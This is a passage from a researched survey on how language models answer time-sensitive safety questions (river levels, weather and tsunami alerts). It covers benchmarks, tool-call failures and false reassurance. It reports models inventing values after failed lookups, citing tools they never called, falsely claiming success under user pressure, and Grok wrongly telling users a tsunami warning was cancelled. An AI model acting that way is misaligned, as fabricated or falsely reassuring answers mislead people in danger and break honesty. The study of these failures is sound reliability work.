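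In most failures on questions about deaths, the model had not searched for the answer. In one set of runs at the low setting, GPT-5.4 made no search for 58.5% of these questions. At the high setting, it searched for 97.5% of them and did better than every other model. So a model that correctly answers "Is the river in flood?" may still suggest a riverside path, without checking for floods, when someone asks for a nice walk this afternoon. Developers can reduce this risk by instructing the model to check local warnings before it recommends anything outdoors.

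### Instructions, more results and retrieval by date

Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3-235B's score by changing only the system prompt. The model scored 16.0% with a general research prompt and 24.6% when the prompt stressed that the questions concerned the present. Its score rose to 28.2% when the prompt required it to establish the current time and convert relative dates, and to 30.6% when the prompt told it to keep past dates apart from today's. The total gain of 14.6 points is larger than the 11 points by which the model's score varied between days, but the last gain of 2.4 points is much smaller and could be chance.

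Models also answer better when given more search results. In April 2023, Vu and colleagues added Google results to GPT-4's prompt, with worked examples of how to weigh them. GPT-4's score on FreshQA rose from 28.6% to 61.4% with one result, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen. With ten results, it scored only 59.2% on the fast-changing questions. The order of the results mattered little: GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest last and 72.4% with a random order.

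Adding dates to the articles and the question in the prompt had a similarly small effect in RealTime QA. GPT-3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 65.9% to 69.3%, while the share of its written answers that exactly matched the answer key stayed at 28.7%.

Other researchers have changed how the search itself treats dates, an approach called time-aware retrieval. The simplest version discards every document outside a range of dates. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), its retrieval scores were about a fifth lower than those of ordinary search. The filter relies on documents' dates, which are often wrong or missing. The system in *TimelyRAG* instead uses time to reorder the results, and it beat both the filter and the method of adding dates to the query.

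In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) adjusted the width of the date range to suit each question. Their system answered 76.2% of a set of 193 questions exactly, compared with 68.4% for a fixed range of two years either side. On a second set of 77 questions, it got one more right than the fixed range. When they switched off parts of the system one at a time, they found that the adjustable range made no difference to the answers on either set. Most of the benefit came from discarding documents about the wrong person or organization.

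The timescale is also far from that of a river. For a question about the present, their system first scores each document by age:

*score = max(0, 1 − age in days / 3650)*

In the invented bridge example, the previous evening's newspaper article would be about 14 hours old at 9:30 a.m. and would score 0.9998, while the 9:15 gauge reading would score 0.999997. These scores are nearly the same, but the system might still pick the reading because it puts the newest of the equally relevant documents first.

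*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) comes closer to the idea of an age tolerance. Its search system estimates the time a page's content describes rather than relying on the publication date, and it predicts how soon information will expire for each query. Compared with the fixed rules of older systems, this raised the accuracy of its judgments about which documents suited a query by 3.4 points. For a river, the predicted expiry time would have to change with the weather.

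### Water levels and power outages

None of these tests reports a score for water levels, storm warnings or power outages, which people ask about in an emergency. RealTime QA and LiveNewsBench cover news, and LiveSearch covers finance. RT-QA has 40 questions on weather and the environment, 34 on public safety and 20 on energy and industry, but Zhou and colleagues give scores by day and level, not by subject. Their weather example asks for an average over the past three days, excluding today, so a model could answer it correctly without knowing the current temperature.

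Even tests that use code to fetch their answers mostly cover facts that change no faster than daily. RT-QA's questions have answers that change daily, weekly or monthly. Wang and colleagues excluded prices that change by the minute, because two runs on the same day would have produced different answer keys. The answer key for a question about a rising river can change within 15 minutes.

Someone could build a similar test for rivers. Wang and colleagues note that their method works wherever a stable data service exists, and USGS and NOAA both run one. The answer key would have to store the time of each reading along with its value, because a grader that compared only the values would mark some correct answers wrong. For example, if the model reports a 9:00 reading of 14.0 feet and the grading program fetches a 9:15 reading of 14.2 feet, the model's answer is correct as long as it gives the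 time and the reading is still within the age tolerance.

The choice of test days matters even more, because on days when no river in the test floods, a model that always answers "no" to "Is the river above flood stage?" gets every question right without looking anything up. Floods happen at irregular times, so to include some, a developer would have to run the test for months or replay recorded alerts as if they were live.

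## How calls to data services fail

A data service returns one short record instead of a web page, so the model has less to misread. But a lookup has several steps, and each can go wrong. In the invented example, the river at the bridge is at 14.2 feet and flood stage is 13 feet.

| Step | Typical failure | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The model answers from memory | "The river normally runs around 5 feet" |
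| Choosing the tool | It picks a similar one | It reports tonight's forecast peak as the present level |
| Finding the station | It picks the wrong place or gauge | It reads a gauge on a tributary that isn't flooding |
| Filling in dates and units | It asks for the wrong day, time zone or unit | It asks for 4 December and gets 11.8 feet |
| Reaching the service | A timeout or an error | No reading comes back, and the model supplies one |
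| Receiving data | The result is empty | A mistyped station number finds nothing, and the model concludes that the bridge has no gauge |
| Reporting the result | The answer misstates a correct reading | "14.2 feet, which is below flood stage" |

Reaching the service and receiving data depend largely on the service. The other five steps are up to the model. If each of those succeeds 97% of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed

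*0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86*

or 86% of the time. The bridge question also needs flood stage, which comes from a second lookup. If that lookup repeats all five steps, the figure drops to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. To get five steps right 97% of the time, a model would have to succeed at each one 99.4% of the time.

The strongest models probably succeed on somewhat more than 97% of steps. *MCP-Atlas* tests general tool use with 1,000 tasks, each requiring three to six calls to real services. Its owner, Scale AI, reported a top pass rate of 83.6% after changing the scoring in April 2026, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed 88.1% and 89.2% in October. If a task passes only when every call succeeds, a pass rate of 89.2% corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per call for three calls and 98% for six. Each call includes several of the steps in the table, so the success rate per step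 would be higher.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave seven models tasks that each required one call, and disturbed one stage of the lookup at a time. The models succeeded on 97.9% of undisturbed tasks and 91.8% of those with altered tool names or descriptions. Success fell to 77.3% when the user's request was vague or contradictory, and to 45.5% when the returned data was damaged or incomplete. The last figure understates the models' performance, because a model had to recover the original answer to pass, and honestly reporting that the data was incomplete didn't count. When people examined 60 cases of missing data, they could recover at least part of the answer in only 68.3% of them.

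Zheng and colleagues then disturbed two stages at once. At medium strength, the models succeeded 62.1% of the time under the more harmful disturbance alone and 88.7% under the milder one alone. Multiplying these rates gives about 55%, but the models succeeded only 44.8% of the time under both. At heavy strength, the product was 21%, close to the measured 20.0%. Multiplying averages is only approximate, but the medium result suggests that a doubtful early choice can make a later error more likely.

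A call may fail for a different reason than the visible error suggests. When Zheng and colleagues disturbed the service's status messages, they traced 63.8% of the failures to a cause other than the visible one. For example, a developer might see a wrong water level for a river and blame the gauge when the model had chosen the wrong station.

### Skipping the tool or ignoring its result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often models fail to make a call they need. It has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool in 750 of them. The tool is a stand-in that returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model probably remembers, so the answer shows whether the model used it. The other 250 are control tasks, which offer the same tools but can be answered without them. Without the control tasks, a model that called a tool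 for every question would look more capable than it was.

A set of fixed rules and two language models each labelled every response, and the majority decided the final label. Nineteen models completed the test, and the table shows six.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
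| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. Once it had made a call, it used the result correctly 98% of the time, so most of its failures came from not calling. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, skipping a call was more common than ignoring the result and inventing details combined. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on almost every control task but was counted as skipping 20.6% of the calls it needed. Soni counts a call only if it runs, so this is probably because many of the model's calls were malformed.

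If the software automatically calls the data service for every question, the model can't skip the call, but it can still ignore the result. Among the 17 models that rarely made unnecessary calls, the typical rate of ignored results, measured by the fixed rules alone, was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices the model remembers compete with the returned ones. A river's usual level might compete with a gauge reading in the same way.

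Soni left two other models out of the ranking because they never made a working call. Several of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. A fault in the test software may explain one model's missing calls, but either way, a user would have seen what looked like an official reading. ToolFailBench doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may skip fewer calls. Each task is a single question, so the test doesn't show whether models repeat a call as time passes.

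### The wrong tool or the wrong station

Weather services often offer tools that look alike. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a question about the wind and temperature at a place on 13 December 2019. The available tools include one that gives forecasts for a pair of coordinates and another that gives past weather for coordinates and a date. A river assistant must similarly choose between a gauge's latest reading and its forecast.

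Clear tool names help models complete tasks. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini completed 21 of 30 tasks when the tools had obscure names and all 30 when the prompt also gave plain ones. In another 30 tasks with confusing requests, telling the model to reason carefully about a tool's inputs made no difference, because it had usually already chosen the wrong tool.

The model then needs a station, but people give place names. "When is high tide at Rye?" could be about Rye in England or Rye in Australia, both near the sea. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), which tests models without tools, found that models tended to assume the English town in a question about the Australian one. Even the best of its 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the city at a given pair of coordinates correctly only 23% of the time. A river assistant has to go the other way, from place name to location,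 but the result shows how imprecise a model's memory of geography can be.

*The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) tested two models by asking each one 100 times for the coordinates of the same landmark. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 metres. The other model's was 317 metres, and its answers clustered tightly around a point too far north, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. An error of 300 metres makes no difference to a city's temperature, but it can put a house on the wrong side of a river or just outside a warning area. The assistant should get coordinates from a map service rather than from memory.

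The nearest gauge isn't always the right one either. *AQUAH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that simulates floods from a request in plain language. One step is to choose the USGS gauge that best represents the outlet of a river basin, the area of land that drains into the river. Three models each made this choice ten times for each of three basins, using maps with the gauges marked and rules such as preferring the lowest gauge on the basin's edge.

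In the simplest basin, all three models chose the same gauge in almost every run. In the next, which had competing tributaries, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct gauge in nine of ten runs, GPT-4o in six, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. In the last basin, the obvious gauge stood just below a dam, and the rules excluded gauges below reservoirs because a dam alters the river's natural flow. The models still chose it in most runs, although GPT-4o avoided it in four of ten. Yan and colleagues suggest also giving the models a map of reservoirs.

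The dam result doesn't apply to live questions, since someone who lives below a dam needs the gauge that the rules excluded. But a gauge on the wrong tributary is as bad for a flood assistant as for a simulation, because it returns a real, recent reading from another river. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may read maps better, but an assistant should still give the station's name and river in its answer so that a local user can notice a mistake.

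### Wrong inputs and empty results

Even with the right station, a model can request the wrong data. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists wrong date calculations, confused time zones and guessed default settings among its error types for AI agents. Suppose someone at the bridge asks for the level at 9:30 p.m. on 5 December, and the model requests all readings for that date from a service that uses UTC. In UTC, 5 December ended at 7 p.m. local time, so the newest reading returned is more than two and a half hours old, even though the service handled the request correctly.

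A service can return an empty result because nothing matches the request or because it didn't recognize part of the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when the request gave the job as "vp" and the size as "51,200". When the job was changed to "vice_president", it found none. When the size was instead changed to "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as with no size at all, so the service had ignored the size. Every response had a success status.

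Li and colleagues then sent altered requests to services from 27 companies. All 111 wrong requests led to an error message when the tool's machine-readable description specified the permitted values or format, but 44 of 61 failed without an error message when only a sentence for human readers explained these rules.

Li and colleagues also gave ordinary tasks to 12 models. One input had at least 18 accepted values, but its description gave only one as an example, and the models got it wrong in all 88 attempts. When the researchers added the list of accepted values to the machine-readable description, the failures fell to 0 of 89. USGS parameter codes are the same kind of input, since nobody could work out the code 00065 from the words "gage height". A river tool should therefore list the codes it accepts.

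Of the full conversations Li and colleagues ran, 94 ended with no records found. The models tried a different value in 11 of these (12%), without success. In 41% of the 94, they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used, and they tested commercial services, not weather or river services. But an assistant that mistyped a station number and then told someone that the river has no gauge would be making the same basic mistake.

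### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces a signal, such as a timeout or an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content doesn't answer the request. Typical examples are partial data and old data, such as the Hunt gauge's last reading, returned after the flood had destroyed the gauge.

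Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool for values it couldn't know, such as a fictional customer's bank balance, and every call failed in one of eight ways. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support, or declined to answer for a false reason. The rates below are for a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

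| What the tool returned | Kind of failure | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A "redacted" label in place of the value | Silent | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | Silent | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | Silent | 18.6% |
| A record without the necessary field | Silent | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Silent | 8.1% |
| A record cut off before the value | Silent | 3.5% |
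| A server error | Loud | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Loud | 0.0% |

The two highest rates overstate the danger to users because they include answers that repeated the useless content. Anyone told that their balance is "#Zx!!" will notice the problem. An outdated water level looks normal, so the 18.6% rate is more worrying for rivers. Only one of 5,111 responses passed on a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

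Partial data causes similar trouble. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four AI agents on multi-step tasks 2,100 times with a planned tool failure. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A river assistant could make the same mistake if its list of gauges stopped before the one that is flooding.

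A silent failure is harder to catch because nothing prompts the model or its software to react, whereas software can respond to an error message by trying again or switching to another source. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of cases. The tool was set to return faulty data on every repeat, and the 55 runs with more than one repeat are too few to show whether repeating the call helped.

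Telling agents to be honest doesn't solve this either. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, false answers after denied access fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data they went from 38% to 40%, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. A program that checked answers against the tool's output, looking for unsupported numbers and recalculating totals, also failed. It left the partial-data rate at 40.7% because the wrong totals followed from the rows the agents had received.

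It takes outside knowledge to detect such a gap, such as how many gauges the list should contain or how recent a reading should be. Software can check this before the model sees the data and turn a silent failure into a loud one. The system in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* learns some of its checks from normal responses. It estimates how often a check will raise a false alarm as

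*1 / (n + 2)*

where *n* is the number of normal responses on which the check held. If the estimate is low enough, the software withholds a value that fails the check and suggests other tools. Otherwise it passes the value on with a warning.

For rivers, the formula could dangerously underestimate the false-alarm rate. If a developer collects 998 responses in dry weather, and the river rises by less than a foot per hour in all of them, the formula gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for a check on that limit. Software that relies on this estimate might withhold a correct reading on the morning of a flood. A check on the reading's time doesn't depend on the weather in this way, and it would have caught the old reading from Hunt.

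### Reporting a failed lookup

Even when a failure is obvious, a model may not tell the user about it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, with 20 each on unavailable web pages, missing attachments, failed programs, denied access and outdated data. Six models were given the user's request and the tool's failed result, and answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. People scored all 3,600 replies.

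| Instructions | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose what failed and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in an evidence record | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The evidence record has four fields. For a failed lookup at the bridge, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
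| Status | Not answered |
| Evidence | The request to the gauge timed out at 9:31 a.m. |
| Limitation | The river's present level is unknown |
| Next action | Try again, or check the National Weather Service's page for this gauge |

The 22.8% figure seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues, whose model gave no dishonest answers after a timeout or server error. The difference probably comes from the users' requests. With the basic instructions, the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested claimed success in 85% of the tasks where the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. Models also did badly on some tasks where the user asked them to hide the failure, while the rates for neutral and urgent requests were near zero. Real users put this kind of pressure on an assistant too, and someone in a car at the edge of the water may well type "just tell me yes or no".

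The plain instruction to disclose failures helped some models more than others. It cut false claims from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the evidence record, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%. The experiment doesn't show which part of the record helped, because its wording, rules and layout changed together. The scorers could also recognize the replies made with the record by their format, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a second scorer's judgments.

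Sethi and colleagues got a similar result with less text. They told the model to begin each answer with a line saying whether the retrieval was OK or had failed, and listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted values. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, even though most failures in their test were silent. Software can also read the status line, and could block the answer or repeat the lookup after a reported failure.

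Neither experiment included successful lookups, so a model that marked every lookup as failed would have scored perfectly on both. In use, the same model would withhold a correct 14.2-foot reading from someone about to drive across the bridge.

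## False reassurance and the choice between answering and holding back

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast sent a tsunami across the ocean. That evening Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves, and added, "Hawaii is safe." According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, Grok repeated the false cancellation to several users, but four minutes after the 3:23 claim it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, also describes the false cancellation.

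The messages that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) sent to Hawaii give the real sequence:

| Time in Hawaii | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m., 29 July | Message 1 issues a tsunami watch |
| 2:43 p.m. | Message 3 issues a tsunami warning |
| 3:51 p.m. | Message 4 continues the warning |
| 7:17 p.m. | Estimated arrival of the first wave |
| 8:09 p.m. | Water at Kahului, on Maui, reaches 1.74 metres above its normal level |
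| 10:38 p.m. | Message 10 replaces the warning with an advisory |
| 8:58 a.m., 30 July | The advisory ends |

The center numbered its messages and sent none between 2:43 and 3:51, so it did not cancel the warning at 3:23. Grok's explanation was also impossible, because nobody could have measured the waves in Hawaii almost four hours before the first one was due. The warning stayed in force for another 7 hours and 15 minutes. The tsunami caused no major damage, but nobody knew that at the time. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025) quotes the governor, Josh Green, telling residents that evening, "If you stay on beaches, you could risk death."

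Grok's answer is false reassurance, which means stating or implying that conditions are safe while an official alert is active. False reassurance is explicit when the answer denies that there is an alert, as Grok's did, and implicit when the answer only describes conditions as harmless, for example "It's a calm evening on the coast." A false alarm is the opposite error, warning a user of a hazard when no official alert is active.

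| The assistant's answer | An alert is active | No alert is active |
|---|---|---|
| "It's safe" | False reassurance | Agrees with the official record |
| "There is a danger" | Agrees with the official record | False alarm |
| "I couldn't check" | The user has to look elsewhere | The user has to look elsewhere |

Both errors depend on which alert is active, and officials can downgrade an alert without ending it. By 11 p.m. on 29 July, an advisory had replaced Hawaii's tsunami warning. Saying "The beaches are safe" would still have been false reassurance, because the advisory warned swimmers and boaters of strong currents. Hawaii's emergency managers gave the all-clear the next day (Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency, *All Clear*, 2025).

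### Replaying recorded weather alerts

The Hawaii incident doesn't show how often assistants make this error. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured the error's frequency with Stormwise, an open-source program he wrote to give voice assistants advice on preparing for severe weather. Earlier, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, he had compared Stormwise with a version that could not see official alerts. That version stated that no alerts were active when the National Weather Service had issued two.

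Stormwise converts a place name to coordinates, then fetches the current weather and the Weather Service's active alerts for that point. It passes these to a language model, which must fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps to take and its reasoning. The model receives each alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the full text.

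Because the Weather Service's data service offers only active alerts and recent history, Fadurudeen recorded alerts as they happened. From 19 to 23 October 2026, a program checked 61 US cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes. He built 117 fixed cases from the recordings: 69 with an active alert, 32 in US cities with none, and 16 in places the Weather Service does not cover. Each case contains the weather and alerts at one moment, so different versions of the assistant can answer questions about the same conditions.

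Fadurudeen ran five versions, all with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. He labelled the answers to the alert cases by hand, without seeing which version produced them. For the quiet cases, a program read the severity from the form.

| Version | False reassurance on alert cases | Any concern on quiet cases | Moderate concern or higher on quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormwise as built | 0 of 66 (0%) | 0% | 0% |
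| Alerts, plain prompt | 0 of 69 (0%) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, plain prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Bare question, no data | 0 of 69 (0%) | No severity given | No severity given |

The last version scored zero on false reassurance without giving any help. When asked "What should I do to prepare in" a given place, the model replied in all 69 alert cases with a question about what the user was preparing for. A test that counted only false reassurance would rank this version equal to the complete system.

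In all 57 cases of false reassurance, the model described calm conditions or no immediate threat without explicitly denying that an alert existed. The versions without alerts still received the current weather. Because forecasters also warn of hazards that have not arrived, an answer could describe a calm sky correctly and still be wrong about the danger. The explicit denial in Tucson may have come from Stormwise's form, which included "no active alerts right now" as an example. Fadurudeen removed the phrase from the plain versions.

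### Telling the model to admit what it can't see

The fourth version told the model to say that it could not see live alerts and to direct the user to official sources. Its rate of false reassurance was higher than without the instruction, but the difference could be chance. McNemar's test, which compares two versions on the same cases, counts only the cases on which they differ. In 14 cases only the version with the instruction gave false reassurance, and in 9 only the version without it did:

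*χ² = (|14 − 9| − 1)² / (14 + 9) ≈ 0.70*

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 40% of the time. Comparing the plain-prompt versions with and without alerts gives 26 cases against none and a value of 24, which chance would almost never produce.

With the instruction, 12 of the 69 answers disclosed the blind spot, compared with none before. Fadurudeen put every answer that disclosed it into a separate category, even if it was also reassuring, so the 44.9% may understate how often answers reassured the user.

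This result differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, whose similar instruction more than halved false claims of success. Their models could see that a tool had failed, while Claude had no sign of a missing alert beyond the instruction. The form may also have contributed. Its severity scale ran from "none" to "extreme" with no "unknown" option, so a model that followed the instruction probably still had to pick a severity.

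### Quiet days

With alerts and a plain prompt, the model never gave false reassurance, but it reported some concern in 28 of the 32 quiet cases (87.5%), rating 27 "minor" and one "moderate". A minor concern may be just ordinary advice about autumn weather, so the 3.1% rate at moderate severity or above is a better measure of false alarms that would worry someone. The 87.5% rate still matters to a person who asks every morning. If an alert is active on 5 days out of 100 and the model flags all 5, it would also report a concern on about 83 of the other 95 days, so about 94% of its concerns would come on days without an alert.

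Stormwise's prompt includes a sentence for quiet days that tells the model to state plainly and briefly that there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen tested this sentence in a second experiment with a preregistered hypothesis. Adding it to the plain prompt cut the rate of any concern from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the full Stormwise prompt raised the rate only from 0% to 3.1%, a difference of one case.

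So the sentence makes a big difference in a short prompt and almost none in a long one, where other instructions seem to have the same effect. A developer with a short prompt can easily add it, but one case in 32 is too little evidence that a longer prompt doesn't need it. Even Stormwise's perfect score on 32 quiet cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%, by the method Fadurudeen uses for his other ranges.

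### Test alerts and a faulty measure

An early version of the dataset had ten tsunami cases, all of them test messages. Fadurudeen noticed only when he read an answer in which Claude had recognized one as a test. He then removed every alert whose status field was not "Actual". Stormwise itself doesn't check that field, so it can present a drill to a user as a real warning.

Checking the code that marks a warning as genuine doesn't always prevent a false alarm. In February 2018, phones across the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean showed a routine test as a tsunami warning. The Weather Service said that at least one private company had released the test as an official warning. The head of the forecasting company AccuWeather replied that the Weather Service had inserted a code marking the message as genuine (Fortune (2018)). If that is right, software that trusted the code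 would have passed the warning on.

Fadurudeen had also written a program that searched answers for phrases typical of false reassurance. It found only 4 of the 57 cases he found by hand, and 17 of the 21 answers it flagged were not false reassurance. By its count, the instruction to disclose cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, so a developer who relied on the program would have concluded that one added instruction nearly solved the problem. Implicit reassurance is hard for such a program to catch because it has no fixed wording. For example, "Light winds and clear skies this afternoon" is harmless on most days but falsely reassuring during a flood warning.

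A pilot with 16 cases had pointed the same way, with no false reassurance under the instruction. Fadurudeen attributes this to the small sample, but that is not enough to explain it. If the true rate were 45%, a sample of 16 would contain no false reassurance about once in 14,000 tries. The pilot probably used easier cases or a measure that missed most of the errors, as the phrase search did.

### How far to trust the replay

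The most serious weakness is that one person built Stormwise, labelled the answers and wrote the categories. He wrote the categories after he had counted false reassurance in 6 of Stormwise's 66 answers (9.1%) in a first round of yes-or-no labelling. The new categories reduced that count to zero by separating answers that denied a hazard from answers that named the alert but played it down and answers that discussed a different hazard. He applied them to every version, but his choice of categories still favoured his own system.

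The counts he published allow a check with stricter definitions:

| Answers counted as failures | Stormwise as built | Alerts, plain prompt | No alerts, plain prompt | No alerts, told to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the hazard | 0% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| Deny it or play down the alert | 5% | 1% | 48% | 49% |
| Deny it, play down the alert or discuss the wrong hazard | 11% | 4% | 75% | 68% |

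Stormwise no longer has a perfect score, but the gap between the versions with and without alerts remains large under every definition. The instruction to disclose makes little difference under any of them. A second person might classify some answers differently, but would have to reclassify a great many to close the gap.

It is less certain that the percentages apply elsewhere. The 69 alert cases came from 59 separate events in five days of late October. Only nine were rated "Severe" and none "Extreme", while 21 were coastal alerts and 11 were about air quality. There were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or fire alerts. The recording computer was asleep 77% of the time, so the data probably lacks many short-lived warnings, such as flash flood warnings. The replay can't show whether a model would be more cautious when the current weather is visibly violent, or whether it would reassure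 people just as often in the quiet hour before a storm.

The study also covers only one model and did not score the quality of the advice. Three of Stormwise's answers to alert cases never arrived, probably because its answers ran close to the software's length limit and sometimes exceeded it. Those users would have received nothing during an active alert.

### "None found" and "not checked"

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and tell the user which applies. For places outside the United States, Stormwise passes the model a note that alerts are unsupported there, because an empty list would look like good news. At the invented bridge, the possible outcomes call for different answers:

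| Outcome of the lookup | Answer |
|---|---|
| Alert found | "A flood warning is in force until 2 p.m." |
| None found | "The National Weather Service listed no alerts for the bridge at 9:30." |
| Not checked | "I couldn't reach the alert service, so I don't know if a warning is in force." |
| Not covered | "The alert service I use doesn't cover this place." |

The software has to distinguish these outcomes before the model sees them. If a request for alerts times out and the code replaces the missing response with an empty list, the model receives the same input as on a quiet day, and no prompt can help it tell the two apart. Stormwise's instruction for quiet days would make things worse, because the model would follow it and state that there are no active alerts.

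"None found" is also a narrower claim than "safe". It covers one source, place and time, and a river can pass flood stage within minutes, as the Guadalupe flood showed. The answer should therefore include the time of the check and draw no conclusion about safety that the lookup doesn't support.

### The argument for holding back

A developer could go further and forbid the assistant to describe a current condition without a reading. The argument for this rule runs as follows:

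1. Whether the river is dangerous now depends on events after the model's training ended.
2. Without a reading, the model can draw only on what is usual for the river.
3. The river is usually safe, so the model will nearly always answer "safe", including on days when it floods.
4. The answer looks the same on both kinds of day, so the user can't tell when it is wrong.
5. Wrongly believing that the river is safe costs the user far more than learning that the assistant has no reading.

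Therefore the model should answer from a reading recent enough for the question or say that it has none.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when floods are rare. If a river floods on 5 days a year, an assistant that always answers "No, it isn't flooding" is right on 360 days, or 98.6% of the time, but wrong on the 5 days when the answer matters. It also tells the user nothing new, because it gives the same answer whatever the river is doing.

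The replay only partly supports the third step. Without alerts, Claude gave false reassurance in 38% of alert cases and reported some concern in nearly all quiet ones, so it didn't answer "safe" every time. But its answers tracked the alerts poorly, and the argument depends only on that. The fourth step is weaker because an assistant could label its answer as a guess, and the fifth is weaker because the consequences depend on what the user does next.

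A value labeled as typical can help a user make sense of a reading from another source, such as when they learn that the river usually stands near 5 feet. For low-stakes decisions, such as choosing clothes, it may be enough by itself. The assistant should therefore be allowed to give typical values, but only after saying that it doesn't know the present one. It should not add that the river is "well below flood stage", because that turns an average into a judgment about today. The replay suggests that instructions alone may not ensure this, since Claude described calm conditions or no immediate threat in 31 of 69 answers even when told to disclose its blind spot.

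If the assistant won't answer, people may turn to worse sources. During the Pacific tsunami, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views, according to Beaty. Official sources can also fail. Aloha State Daily reported that the Hawaii emergency agency's website appeared to be down at 3:30 p.m., while people were looking for evacuation maps, and was back by 4:28. A bare "I can't help with that" would have been a poor answer during that hour.

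But an assistant can hold back on the one thing it doesn't know and still help with the rest. It can name the office that issues the warnings, explain how to find out whether an address lies in an evacuation zone, and advise moving to higher ground until the user has confirmed the status. The objection is also a reason to connect the assistant to official alerts. In the replay, the assistant gave no false reassurance when it had alert data, and it had no need to hold back on those cases. It is still unclear how many people give up or go to a worse source after an assistant declines to answer, and the harm from holding back depends partly on that number.

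### What a wrong answer costs

The remaining objection is that people stop listening to an assistant that is always cautious. How much caution is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *Cf* the cost of a false alarm and *Cm* the cost of a miss, meaning a danger that the user wasn't warned about. If the assistant warns, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cf*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *Cm*. Warning is cheaper when

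*p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)*

If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%.

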